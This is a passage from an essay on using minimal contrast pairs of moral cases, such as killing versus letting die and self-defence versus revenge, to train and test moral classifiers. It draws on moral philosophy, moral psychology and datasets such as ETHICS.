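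Brown argues that additivity itself is harmless, since almost any set of values can be written as a sum in this way. The mistake is to add up overlapping parts, which counts some of them twice, and Brown argues that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for it.

This defends addition but doesn't support generalizing from one pair. When a virtuous person becomes happy, "vicious or happy" replaces "vicious or unhappy" among the true claims, and the total rises from 1 to 3. When a vicious person becomes happy, "virtuous or happy" replaces "virtuous or unhappy", and the total falls from 0 to −1. The two changes involve different parts, so we can't infer anything about the value of one from the value of the other.

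Something similar is true of a classifier that adds up weights. Multiplying out Rule B gives 1 − 4*k* + 4*kd*, and *kd* is 1 only when Jill kills an attacker. If someone gives the classifier "kills an attacker" as a separate feature, it can follow Rule B by addition. But it has to learn that feature's weight from cases with attackers in them, because the feature is absent from all other cases.

### What a shared motive can hide

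Even if the additive picture were correct, Rachels's pair might be a poor test of it. Smith and Jones are both greedy, and both are prepared to drown a child. In a 1995 reply, Winston Nesbitt argues that this is why we condemn them equally. Jones would have killed his cousin if he had needed to. A man who let his cousin die but would never have killed him might be less bad than either.

We can't check this by changing Jones alone, because a Jones who would never have killed anyone differs from Smith both in what he does and in what he is willing to do. We also can't make Smith unwilling to kill, since he kills on purpose. A better test gives both agents a decent motive, so that neither is a villain whichever option he takes. The drivers in Foot's two rescues have such a motive, and the verdicts on the two cases differ.

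The philosopher Warren Quinn offers a different explanation, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when unjustified. His example is the right to keep people out of your home. The police can override this right more easily than ordinary citizens can, since they sometimes have good grounds to enter. But when the police break in without justification, their act is no less wrong than a citizen's, and if anything worse. In the same way, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, although the two are equally bad when unjustified.

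As with the drunken theft, two acts can differ in this way even when both are judged impermissible. But Rachels makes the stronger claim that Jones behaves no better than Smith. Quinn can accept this too, because Smith and Jones are equal in motive and expected harm, and he holds that blame depends far more on these than on how much it would have taken to justify the act.

Frances Kamm goes further and doubts that the two men are morally on a par. She asks us to suppose that the drowned boy could come back to life, but only if the man responsible died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm claims that we could permissibly kill Smith to bring the boy back, but not Jones. If she is right, there is a moral difference between the cases after all, which we miss when we ask only who behaved worse. But somebody might agree with her about what we may do to each man and explain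 it by what killers owe their victims, without accepting that Smith behaved worse.

Kamm also equalises cases, which means removing other differences that could produce or conceal a difference in the verdicts. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it. Derek Parfit used this verdict to argue that, when we decide whether to redirect a threat, it does not matter which group it is already heading towards. Kamm puts five people on *each* track. If the trolley's initial direction did not matter, the bystander could turn it or not, as he pleased, but it seems clear that he must leave it alone. She concludes that turning the trolley in the original case is permissible even though its initial direction matters, a fact that the difference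 of four lives had concealed.

When equalising a pair of cases, it is easy to overlook the options open to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hill's objection that Jones could have either killed his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith could not have brought about his cousin's death merely by standing by. Hill therefore adds a man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones and infers that killing is worse than letting die. But someone who kills a boy who is about to die anyway seems to want to do the killing himself. We may be condemning that desire, in which case equalising the options has introduced a difference in motive.

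### Reasons that change sides

Under Rule B, killing stops counting against an act when the victim is an attacker. Jonathan Dancy's holism even allows a feature to count *in favour* of one act and against another.

He gives two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and is no longer even an outweighed reason to believe that it is red. In his second example, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in private life and you want to protest.

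According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism, holists say that any reason *could* count differently in another case, which is compatible with some reasons in fact always counting the same way. So even if killing counted against an act in every pair anybody wrote, that wouldn't refute holism.

Pairs can still be useful if holism is true. Dancy thinks we can understand a difficult case by looking at a simpler one, which shows us "not how things must be here, but how they might very well be". He compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker knows that it is used one way in "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and another way in "two and two make four", and can handle new uses without a rule that covers all of them.

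The best evidence that a feature can count against one act and in favor of another would be two pairs in which adding the feature changes the verdict in opposite directions. Suppose that Jill's driving across a public park is permissible if it is legal and impermissible if it is illegal. Now suppose she holds a noisy midnight gathering on a residential street. If an unjust law bans such gatherings, hers is a protest and perhaps permissible. If no law bans them, she is just waking people up, and the gathering is impermissible. If illegality is the only thing that changes within each pair, no rule on which it always counts against an act can fit all four verdicts.

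Guarini's contributory standards are such rules, since they let only the strength of a feature vary. They can handle the killing of an attacker. If killing an attacker lowers the score by 0.5 instead of 4, the act scores 0.5 and is still permissible, so we can't tell from the verdict whether killing has stopped counting or counts for very little. But no change in strength can turn a reason against an act into a reason for it. Someone who accepts Guarini's standards has to say that the two gatherings differ in more than their legality, because only one is a protest and the value of protesting counts in its favour. On this account, the illegality still counts slightly against the gathering, although it also makes the protest possible.

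Generalists can reply in the same spirit to other examples. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss one that particularists often use, the enjoyment of cruelty. Enjoyment is normally a reason to do something, but if you would enjoy an act because it humiliates somebody, your enjoyment counts against it. Opponents of holism answer that this description leaves out part of the reason. They say the full reason is that you would enjoy the act *non-sadistically*, which always counts in favour of the act. Joseph Raz adds that when enjoyment favours one act and not another, something must explain the difference, and that whatever explains it is part of the reason.

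Cullity, who wrote the half of the work on this question, thinks the repair is harder than it looks because sadism isn't the only exception. People can also enjoy watching harm without malice, or enjoy destruction that harms nobody. The only short way to cover all the exceptions may be to say that the enjoyment must be morally permissible. A pair built on that feature would be trivial, like the pair in which Jill kills Jack "justifiably" and "unjustifiably". Cullity takes a middle position, on which some considerations count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other considerations never reverse in this way.

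Without denying holism, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a principle can itself list the conditions under which a feature counts. Under Rule B, for example, killing counts against an act unless the victim is an attacker. The effect of killing then depends on context, as holists claim, but the rule has no exceptions of its own. Holism alone therefore doesn't show that morality lacks principles. A particularist can still doubt that anybody could finish the list, and Rule B already lacks a condition for people who overreact to an attack. This doubt is more pressing than holism itself for someone revising a classifier, because each missing condition leaves a kind of case that the classifier may get wrong.

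### Choosing the next pair

If we accept the verdicts on a diverging pair, we can conclude that the feature that differs, or something that comes with it, matters in that context. For any other context, this is only a hypothesis. We can conclude even less from a matching pair.

Further pairs help only if their contexts differ in some way that could change the result. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Thomson describes two men who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert's wife puts it in her own coffee by mistake, and he withholds the antidote. They seem equally bad, but this adds little to what we learned from Smith and Jones, since all four men want their victim dead. Thomson uses another pair to show how weak the inference from one pair to a general rule is. One woman cuts off a man's head to kill him. Another punches a man in the nose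 because she wants him dead and knows he has an unusual condition that will make the punch fatal. What they do is equally bad, but nobody would conclude that cutting off heads is in general no worse than punching noses.

It is better to write down the rules that could explain the verdicts so far and look for a case in which they disagree. Killing an attacker was such a case for Rules A and B. Finding one is sometimes harder. Consider a third rule:

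Rule C: score = 1 − 4*k* + 4*d*

Under Rule C, killing always counts against an act, and Jack's being an attacker counts in its favour by the same amount. Killing an attacker scores 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, as it does under Rule B. Rules B and C give the same verdicts in all four cases in the earlier table, but they express different views. Under Rule B an attack removes the objection to killing, while under Rule C the objection remains and the attack offsets it.

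We can separate the two rules by adding a feature bad enough to make the verdict depend on the difference between them. Suppose that whatever Jill does to survive also cripples a bystander, which lowers the score by 3 under both rules.

| The act also cripples a bystander | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|
| Jill lets an innocent Jack die | −2, impermissible | −2, impermissible |
| Jill kills an innocent Jack | −6, impermissible | −6, impermissible |
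| Jill lets an attacking Jack die | −2, impermissible | 2, permissible |
| Jill kills an attacking Jack | −2, impermissible | −2, impermissible |

The rules now differ on letting an attacker die. If Jill may not cripple a bystander to escape while an innocent Jack dies, it is hard to see why she may do so when Jack is an attacker, since his attack doesn't make the bystander's injury more acceptable. Someone who judges the case this way should prefer Rule B. The obvious cases, in which Jill kills Jack, would not have revealed this reason to prefer it.

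Without particular rivals in mind, we have to vary the context more systematically. Suppose nine other features, each present or absent, might alter the effect of killing. They give 2⁹ = 512 possible contexts, and so 512 pairs, too many for most people to judge carefully. If we can assume that a change in the effect never requires changing more than one of the nine features, ten pairs are enough. One pair uses a starting context, and each of the other nine uses that context with a different feature changed.

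The starting context should be one where the verdict could easily go either way. If the agents are as wicked as Smith and Jones, or if four extra lives are at stake, a real effect may be too small to change the verdict in any of the ten pairs. The assumption about single features can also be wrong. Perhaps killing stops counting against Jill only if Jack is attacking her *and* she can't escape. If Jack is innocent and Jill can easily escape in the starting context, changing either feature alone leaves killing as bad as before, and we discover the effect only by writing a pair that changes both.

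## Writing a pair and settling its two verdicts

Somebody who wants to teach a classifier a distinction can write a contrast pair for it in six steps:

1. Choose a base case on whose verdict people agree.
2. Name the feature to change.
3. Make the smallest edit to the description that changes this feature.
4. List everything else that the edit has changed.
5. Collect verdicts on both cases from people who did not write them.
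6. Keep the pair, repair it, or discard it.

The fourth step is the easiest to neglect. Writers know which feature they meant to change, so they may not notice that they also changed others.

### The base case

Starting from a clear case is usually best. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, kept divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment out of the everyday moral judgments in their ETHICS dataset. An error in the base verdict also does more harm in a pair than elsewhere. If a writer mistakenly labels Jill's killing in self-defence impermissible, her two killings have the same verdict in the training data, and the classifier learns that self-defence makes no difference.

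A borderline case is still better for detecting a weak feature, but judges are likely to disagree about it, and even the order of presentation can change their verdicts.

The best base cases have a clear verdict that depends on a single feature. Nearly everyone would permit Jill to kill Jack in self-defence but condemn the killing if he had not attacked her. There may be no such case for a feature that makes an act only slightly worse, such as having planned a lie in advance. The writer then needs a borderline lie and many judges, or a rating scale instead of two labels.

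### Making the edit

Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the phenomena a dataset should cover before editing anything. For moral cases, the list might include consent, promises and self-defence. A writer who has not named the feature to change may make the second case worse in every way that comes to mind.

The edit should not give away the verdict. For the part of ETHICS on character traits, Hendrycks and colleagues told writers to avoid obvious words, such as "slap" for an aggressive person or "brag" for an arrogant one, so that nobody could guess the trait from one word.

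Readers also fill in whatever a description leaves out. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) noticed that some items in Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test for language models, are under-specified, such as "I cut many of the children's hair last week." The narrator could be a hairdresser, or a teacher who didn't ask anyone. If the contrast case adds "without their parents' permission", judges have to guess whether the parents gave permission in the base case. It is safer to write "with their parents' permission" in one case and "without their parents' permission" in the other.

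Nobody can fill every gap this way, so writers have to rely on some ordinary assumptions. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might do it to rescue someone.

### Hidden second differences

Most people would probably condemn "Jill kills Jack to save Anna" and permit "Jill allows Jack to die to save Anna." The writer meant the pair to differ only in Jill's part in the death, but readers may picture two very different events.

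| | "Jill kills Jack" | "Jill allows Jack to die" |
|---|---|---|
| Jill's causal role | she brings about his death | she does not prevent it |
| Her intention | she probably means him to die | she may only foresee it |
| Certainty when she acts | his death is almost certain | somebody else might still help him |
| Violence | she may attack him | none |
| Jack's situation beforehand | he may be perfectly safe | he is already in danger |

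Any of these rows could explain the difference in verdict, so the pair doesn't show that killing is worse than letting die. To repair it, the writer has to fix the intention, the certainty and the violence in both descriptions. Here is one attempt, which borrows its fumes from an example of Philippa Foot's:

- Anna has swallowed poison and will die without a drug. Jill prepares the only dose and gives it to her. She knows that Jack, in the next room, will certainly die, because he has swallowed the same poison.
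- Anna has swallowed poison and will die without a drug. Jill prepares the only dose and gives it to her. She knows that Jack, in the next room, will certainly die, because preparing the drug fills his room with deadly fumes.

In both cases, Jill acts to save Anna, is certain that Jack will die, neither wants nor needs his death, and never touches him. One person lives and one dies, so the numbers don't favour either verdict.

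The cases still differ in more than Jill's causal role. In the first case, but not the second, Jack is in danger before she acts. That is part of what it means to let somebody die, so no edit can remove it. Jill would also have to give Jack the drug to save him in the first case, whereas in the second she would only have to refrain from preparing it. Someone who thinks this second difference matters needs another pair.

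The repair may change the verdicts, so the writer has to collect them again. Letting Jack die seems permissible and killing him with fumes seems impermissible, so the verdicts still seem to differ. If judges found both permissible, then intention, certainty or violence probably produced the difference in the original pair.

Psychologists often compare two trolley cases, Switch and Push, that differ both in physical contact and in whether the death is a means or a side effect. In Switch, the agent diverts the trolley away from five people, and one person dies as a side effect. In Push, the agent pushes a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, killing him as a means of saving the five. A cleaner pair would compare Push with a case where the agent drops the man through a trapdoor, because his death is a means in both.

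*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate variables, called personal force and intention of harm, in its benchmark for models that process both images and text. It adds a third, self-benefit, which is whether the agent gains from acting. Three variables with two values each give eight versions of a dilemma. These can form 28 pairs, but only 12 differ in exactly one variable, so somebody who picks two versions at random will more often than not get a hidden second difference.

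Self-benefit is the easiest of the three to change on its own. In one of their dilemmas, the agent sees a starving stranger eating food that belongs to someone else and can ignore the theft. Adding that the agent will receive a bonus for ignoring it changes self-benefit and nothing else in the story.

### One difference or two

Whether a pair differs in one feature depends on how we describe the pair, as with "Jill kills Jack in revenge" and "Jill kills Jack in self-defence".

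| Description | Revenge case | Self-defence case | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "in revenge" | "in self-defence" | 1 |
| A single entry for the motive | revenge | self-defence | 1 |
| A list of motives, each present (1) or absent (0) | revenge 1, self-defence 0 | revenge 0, self-defence 1 | 2 |
| The same list, plus whether Jack attacks | revenge 1, self-defence 0, attack 0 | revenge 0, self-defence 1, attack 1 | 3 |

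How the cases are described affects what a classifier learns. The perceptron from earlier has features for a constant, killing, self-defence and revenge, and its starting weights are (0, −1, 0, 0). The self-defence case is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the revenge case is (1, 1, 0, 1). After two corrections on each, the weights are (0, −1, 2, −2) and both verdicts are correct. But revenge now counts as heavily against an act as self-defence counts in its favour. If Jack attacks Jill and she kills him both to save herself and in revenge for an earlier attack, the score is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so the classifier condemns her, although nothing in the pair supports that verdict.

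The writer can change one motive at a time by keeping the revenge and adding the self-defence. In the base case, Jill kills Jack in revenge. In the contrast case, she wants revenge just as much, but he is attacking her and she also kills him to save her life. This removes the hidden difference in the original pair, so the two cases differ in only one motive. But while both of the original verdicts were clear, the second verdict is now less certain, because some judges may think that her wish for revenge taints the killing.

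There is no uniquely correct way to describe the cases. We could invent a single feature, "in revenge and not in self-defence", so that the original cases differ in only one feature, or we could split self-defence into separate features for an attack, a threat to life and a purpose. If the classifier uses a fixed list of features, the writer should count differences on that list. A classifier that reads text has no such list, so the writer has to choose one, preferably made up of features that people would give as reasons for a verdict, and record it with the pair.

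Counting changes in the text is no substitute for checking which facts changed. In the beard scenario, changing one letter turned "shame" into "shave" and reversed the scenario's moral character. Replacing "in self-defence" with "to protect herself" changes many letters but hardly any facts.

### Showing the cases to judges

Psychologists distinguish three ways of presenting two cases. In *separate* evaluation, each judge sees only one of them. In *sequential* evaluation, each judge sees one after the other. In *joint* evaluation, each judge sees both side by side.

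When people judge two cases one after the other, the order can affect their verdicts. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, describe an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who asked people to rate acts in Push and Switch scenarios on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". Each participant rated two pairs in random order. The average rating of Switch differed by half a point depending on whether people had read Push first, and those who had were more likely to rate the two cases the same. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that such effects are widespread in studies of paired moral dilemmas.

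Rehren and Blunden point out that half a point is less than a tenth of the scale. A shift that small probably would not reverse the verdict on a clear case, but it could on a borderline one. It is a particular problem for contrast pairs because it makes the two cases look more alike, so a diverging pair may appear to match if judges see the wrong case first.

Judges who change their verdicts in this way may not be making a mistake. Campbell and Kumar think participants see no relevant difference between the cases and adjust one verdict to be consistent with the other. If so, the second verdict might be the more considered one. Other psychologists think people treat the first case as evidence about the second, or carry over the first case's most noticeable causal structure. Rehren and Blunden object that Campbell and Kumar offer no empirical evidence for preferring their explanation.

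Joint evaluation changes what people pay attention to. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people how ethical it was to fund cancer treatments, using pairs in which one treatment saved more patients and the other caused less suffering. Across three studies with 500 participants, the priority people gave to survival depended on the method. In the third, they gave it more priority when they saw the treatments side by side than when they saw them one at a time. A common explanation is that a number, such as a survival rate, is hard to evaluate without another to compare it with. In earlier work by Erlandsson, people who saw aid programmes one at a time rated them similarly however many lives they would save, but the number strongly influenced ratings when people saw the programmes together.

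Separate evaluation is a good way to collect the two verdicts because judges cannot see which feature the writer changed. But it may miss a real difference in numbers, so a second group should judge the cases side by side and name any difference besides the intended one. The writer can be fairly confident in the verdicts if both groups give the same two. Otherwise the pair needs more work, because neither method is automatically right.

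The order of facts within a case also matters. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) varied whether people learned an agent's intention or the outcome first, and found that people relied more on whichever came last. The two descriptions in a pair should therefore present their facts in the same order.

The question also needs care. In a second experiment, Leloup and colleagues found that judging how wrong an act was first affected people's judgments about punishment, but judging punishment first did not affect their judgments of wrongness. Asking people what they would do may not differ much from asking what is appropriate. In *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, participants chose what they would do, and they approved of harm about as often as people in earlier studies who judged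 whether it was appropriate.

### How many judges

For the short moral scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each one and kept it if at least four agreed. Chance can easily produce such a majority. If the public is evenly divided about a case and five people judge it independently, the probability that at least four agree is 12/32, or 37.5%. With ten judges and the same 80% threshold, it falls to 11%, and with twenty to about 1%. The extra judges eliminate few good cases. A case on which 90% of people agree reaches the threshold about 92% of the time with five judges and 93% with ten.

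A simple majority is a poor standard for pairs, however many judges there are. Out of 100 people, 45 might permit both of two acts, 45 might condemn both, and 10 might permit only the first. Then 55 people permit the first act and 55 condemn the second, so the majority verdicts differ even though only 10 people draw the distinction. If at least 80 permit the first and at least 80 condemn the second, then at least 60 do both. When the same people judge both cases, the writer can directly count how many permit the first act and condemn the second.

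To measure agreement across a whole collection, researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each label a random 90% of the cases impermissible would agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If two actual judges label cases in the same proportions and agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In a collection of diverging pairs, half the cases are permissible, so chance agreement is about 50% and the same 91% gives a kappa of 0.82. A high kappa still doesn't guarantee that the judges agree about any particular pair.

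### When judges disagree

If judges disagree about a case, the writer should first ask them what they took the facts to be. Those who condemned the haircuts may have imagined a teacher acting without permission, while the others imagined a hairdresser. If so, the writer should rewrite the description and collect new verdicts.

Judges who agree on the facts may still disagree about the verdict, and rewriting the pair will not resolve that. The simplest response is to discard the pair. The writer can also label the case with the share of judges who permit it, so that a classifier using logistic regression has a target of, say, 0.6 instead of 1 or 0. Or the writer can adopt the verdicts of one group or moral outlook and say so, in which case the classifier learns that outlook.

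Discarding every disputed pair leaves only easy distinctions, so the training data contain no cases on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 scenarios on which votes split roughly evenly and used them to test whether models could recognize disagreement.

Agreement within one group of judges may not extend to another. The writers and judges for ETHICS came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten English-speaking workers in India relabelled each short test scenario, their majority verdicts matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. At that rate, if mismatches occurred independently, both verdicts in a pair would match only about 88% of the time.

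### Three existing collections

The commonsense part of ETHICS contains about 10,000 short scenarios written by paid online workers who had passed a qualification test. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The two had to be similar in spelling, measured by how many characters one must insert, delete, replace or swap to turn the first into the second. About 11,000 more scenarios are longer posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. These votes are less independent than the workers' labels, because people cast them by upvoting comments that already contain a verdict.

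Ma and colleagues report a typical pair from Moral Scenarios, which draws on ETHICS. "I drive very fast when I'm on a racetrack" counts as not wrong, and "I drive very fast when I'm in the suburbs" counts as wrong. The edit replaces one phrase but changes the danger to bystanders, the legality of the speed, and what other drivers expect. To learn which of these changes matters, we would need more cases, such as speeding on an empty desert road, which is illegal but endangers hardly anyone except the driver.

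The labels in ETHICS are also asymmetrical. "Not clearly wrong" covers both innocent acts and doubtful ones, so it doesn't mean quite the same as "permissible".

Gardner and colleagues instead had researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its authors, judge how small an edit should be. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took between 17 and 50 hours. The edits were not always minimal in the sense needed here. One editor changed four passages to turn a negative film review into a positive one.

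For four of the datasets, members of the team also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and their edited versions, and nobody answered items they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, but on one reading comprehension dataset their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4. Some of those edits had evidently made the questions harder or less clear. Writers of moral pairs could use the same check to find bad edits before attributing mistakes to the classifier.

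Yang and colleagues leave most of the writing to software. Their program fills in templates for 23 dilemmas, each in eight versions, and a language model rewrites the text to make it more natural. The program then produces an image containing the text and a scene in the style of a video game. In one part of the collection, with 71,895 samples, two groups of equal size have conflicting interests and differ in only one attribute, which may be species, colour, gender, profession, age, wealth, fitness or education. The program chooses the other attributes at random and gives both groups the same ones.

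The contrast here is between groups within one dilemma, but two images can also form a contrast pair, such as when a trolley threatens a doctor in one and a chef in the other. Backgrounds vary at random, so the images may also differ in irrelevant details. These differences should average out over thousands of images, but differences that come with the attribute itself will not. For example, the list of professions includes "thief", and replacing a doctor with a thief also changes whether the person has committed crimes.

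The file that accompanies each image records the attributes but not a correct verdict, because Yang and colleagues use the images to measure how models' choices change. Pairs that differ only in a person's skin colour hardly need judges, since the verdict should be the same for both images. Somebody would have to collect verdicts for pairs that differ in age or profession before using them to train a classifier.

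## Finding pairs automatically

Someone who writes a contrast pair about self-defence already suspects that self-defence matters. A program that searches for pairs has no such starting point, so its task is circular. It needs contrast pairs to learn which features are morally relevant, but it can't recognise that two cases differ in just one relevant feature until it has learned which features are relevant.

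Suppose a program has two reports. In one, Jill kills Jack in the kitchen on a Tuesday while he is attacking her. In the other, she kills him in the garden on a Friday, and he is not attacking anybody. We can treat these as a contrast pair about self-defence because we already know that the place and the day don't matter. The program has only a list of three differences. If it accepts only pairs that match in every detail but one, it will find almost none, since few real events are that similar. If it ignores some details, it has to choose which ones, and it might ignore the attack.

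*AI and Similarity* (Rissland, 2006) describes the same circularity in law. Programs that learn a concept usually start with a fixed list of features, but people may have to learn the features along with the concept. In American bankruptcy law, for example, the idea of a good repayment plan changed at the same time as the idea of good faith, on which it depends. Similarly, whether Jill acts in self-defence if she strikes first is partly a moral question, so a program can't determine the answer from the facts alone.

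A correct list of relevant features would remove the circularity, but the search would still be difficult. The features combine into a very large number of cases, and somebody trustworthy has to supply a verdict for each new one. The list may also omit relevant features, such as whether Jill could have escaped. A program that compares cases only on the listed features cannot find the missing ones, however well it learns which listed features matter.

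### Counting the pairs

Guarini's network for moral cases has a vocabulary of 2 actions, 6 possible motives and 8 possible consequences. Suppose that each case has one of the actions, and that each motive and consequence is either present or absent. There are then 2 × 2¹⁴ = 32,768 possible cases. Each has 15 contrast cases, because we can change the action or any one of the 14 other features. Multiplying 32,768 by 15 counts every pair twice, so there are 245,760 contrast pairs. (This is arithmetic about the vocabulary, not a result from Guarini's experiments, and it ignores whether Jack or Jill performs the act.)

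There are many contrast pairs, but they are a tiny share of all pairs. Each case has 15 contrast cases among the 32,767 others, so two cases picked at random have only a 0.046% chance of being a contrast pair. A random sample of 326 cases, about 1% of the total, contains 52,975 pairs, and we should expect about 24 of them to be contrast pairs.

Most of those 24 would be matching pairs. Suppose the correct rule is that killing is impermissible except in self-defence and everything else is permissible. Changing the action then affects the verdict only when self-defence is absent, and changing self-defence affects it only when the act is a killing. The other 13 features never affect it. So only one contrast pair in 15 is a diverging pair, and the sample would contain one or two.

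The number of pairs also depends heavily on the length of the list. If we add five irrelevant features, such as the day and the room, the expected number of contrast pairs in a random sample of 326 cases falls from 24 to 1. If we leave out a relevant feature, the program finds more pairs, but some of them are false because their cases also differ in the feature we left out.

### Scanning a case base

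The simplest method is to compare every pair of cases in an existing collection and keep the pairs that differ in only one listed feature. A computer can make 52,975 comparisons almost instantly, and nobody has to supply new verdicts because the cases already have them.

Cases written by people are not a random sample of the possible ones. Writers often produce variations on one story, so contrast pairs may be much more common than the arithmetic suggests. But suppose every case in a collection has exactly one motive and one consequence, which allows 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 cases. Replacing revenge with self-defence, as before, changes two entries on the list. The only pairs that differ in a single entry are the 48 in which the action changes, so even a complete scan would find no contrast pair for a motive.

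A scan is also sensitive to wrong verdicts. Suppose again that one contrast pair in 15 really diverges, and that 5% of the verdicts in the collection are wrong, at random. About 15% of the contrast pairs would then have different recorded verdicts, and around 60% of those would be matching pairs with one wrong verdict. People therefore need to check both verdicts in every pair the scan finds, which removes part of the method's advantage.

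Scanning can also show that the list of features is incomplete. If two cases match on every listed feature but have different verdicts, then either a verdict is wrong or the cases differ in a relevant feature that is not on the list. The program narrows the search to these two cases, and a person can then read the original stories to look for the missing feature. For instance, Jill may have had an easy way to escape in only one of them.

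### Halving the differences

Most collections contain plenty of pairs whose cases have opposite verdicts and differ in several features. We can turn any of these into a contrast pair by asking for a few more verdicts. The procedure is the one software engineers use to find which of many changes broke a program:

1. Take a permissible case and an impermissible one.
2. Make a new case by changing about half of the features in which they differ.
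3. Ask people for a verdict on the new case.
4. Keep the new case and whichever of the two old ones has the opposite verdict.
5. Repeat until only one difference remains.

If two killings differ in all 14 motives and consequences, four new verdicts are always enough to reach a pair with a single difference. The first leaves 7 differences, the second at most 4, the third at most 2, and the fourth 1. This works for any moral rule, even if features interact in complicated ways, because the two cases we keep always have opposite verdicts.

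Here is an example with four differences. In every case, Jill kills Jack.

| Case | For money | In self-defence | Many lives saved | Bystander hurt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case 1 | yes | no | no | yes | impermissible |
| Starting case 2 | no | yes | yes | no | permissible |
| New case 1 | no | yes | no | yes | permissible |
| New case 2 | no | no | no | yes | impermissible |

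New case 1 takes its motives from starting case 2 and its consequences from starting case 1. Suppose judges permit it. We then keep it and starting case 1 as a pair that differs only in Jill's motives. New case 2 removes the money without adding self-defence. If judges condemn it, the two new cases are a diverging pair about self-defence.

Halving avoids much of the circularity because it requires a list of the differences between two cases, but not knowledge of which ones are relevant. Nobody had to know beforehand that self-defence matters.

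New case 2 is a problem because Jill kills Jack for no stated reason, and each judge may imagine a different motive. Halving often produces cases like this because it combines parts of two stories that were never meant to go together. It could produce a killing in self-defence without an attacker, or one that saves many lives although nobody was in danger. Judges can refuse to give a verdict on such a case, but then we have to try another combination and may need more than four verdicts. We can also change connected features together, although the final pair may then still differ in several features.

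The result also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose we had added self-defence first and kept the money, so that Jill kills Jack both to save herself and for profit. If judges permit this, we get a pair about self-defence. If they condemn it, we get a pair about money, because taking the money away makes the killing permissible. Either pair would be correct, but each run isolates only one feature in one context. To find that the other feature matters too, we would have to run the procedure again with a different order or different starting cases.

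We can test whether the list of differences is complete by collecting one more verdict. We edit the story of the impermissible case so that it matches the permissible case on every listed feature. If judges still condemn it, something not on the list must explain why the original verdicts differed.

### Searching near the boundary

A program can also use the classifier to choose which cases to examine. The classifier's *boundary* is where its verdict changes. For a classifier that adds up weights, this is where the sum is zero. A small edit is most likely to change the verdict on cases near the boundary, so they seem a good place to look for contrast pairs.

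Rissland lists several ways to make up cases near a boundary. One is to construct a case midway between a group of positive examples and a group of negative ones. Another is to take neighbouring cases on either side of a known change in classification. She notes that these methods need a measure of distance between cases. Any such measure weights the features, equally or unequally, so it already relies on an assumption about how relevant each one is.

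A more serious problem is that the boundary shows where a classifier's verdict changes, not where it should change. The earlier classifier gave positive weight only to lives saved and no weight to self-defence. If we search for single changes that alter its verdict on a killing, we find only changes in the number of lives saved. Adding or removing self-defence never changes the sum, so the search cannot produce the pair that would be most useful for revising the classifier. The search would do even worse with a classifier that condemned every killing, because no edit to a killing's circumstances would change its verdict.

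Boundary search is better at finding distinctions that a classifier should not make, such as a verdict that changes when Jack and Jill swap names.

Trainers can improve the search by training several classifiers on the same cases and looking for new cases that they classify differently. If one classifier relies on self-defence and another on lives saved, their verdicts will differ when Jill kills Jack in self-defence and no other lives are at stake. People can then judge the case. But classifiers trained on the same data often have the same gaps, and this method can't find a distinction that all of them lack.

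### Comparing precedents

Lawyers have long looked for relevant differences between cases. A lawyer who wants a court to follow an earlier decision, or *precedent*, argues that the new case resembles it. The opposing lawyer *distinguishes* the precedent by pointing to a difference that matters. Since the 1980s, researchers have written programs that do something similar.

Kevin Ashley completed one of the first, HYPO, for his doctoral dissertation in 1987. It generates arguments about the theft of trade secrets by comparing a new dispute with past ones. As Rissland explains, it relies on *dimensions*, each of which records one way to argue about a case and how changes in the facts strengthen or weaken that argument. For example, the more often a company has voluntarily disclosed its secret, the harder it is to blame a particular competitor for the leak.

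HYPO can use its dimensions to generate cases. It can make a dispute stronger or weaker for one side, push a fact to an extreme, or change the facts so that an argument that narrowly failed to apply now applies. If it changes only the number of disclosures, the old and new disputes are a contrast pair. But HYPO avoids the circle because a lawyer had already learned that disclosures matter, and somebody built that into the program as a dimension.

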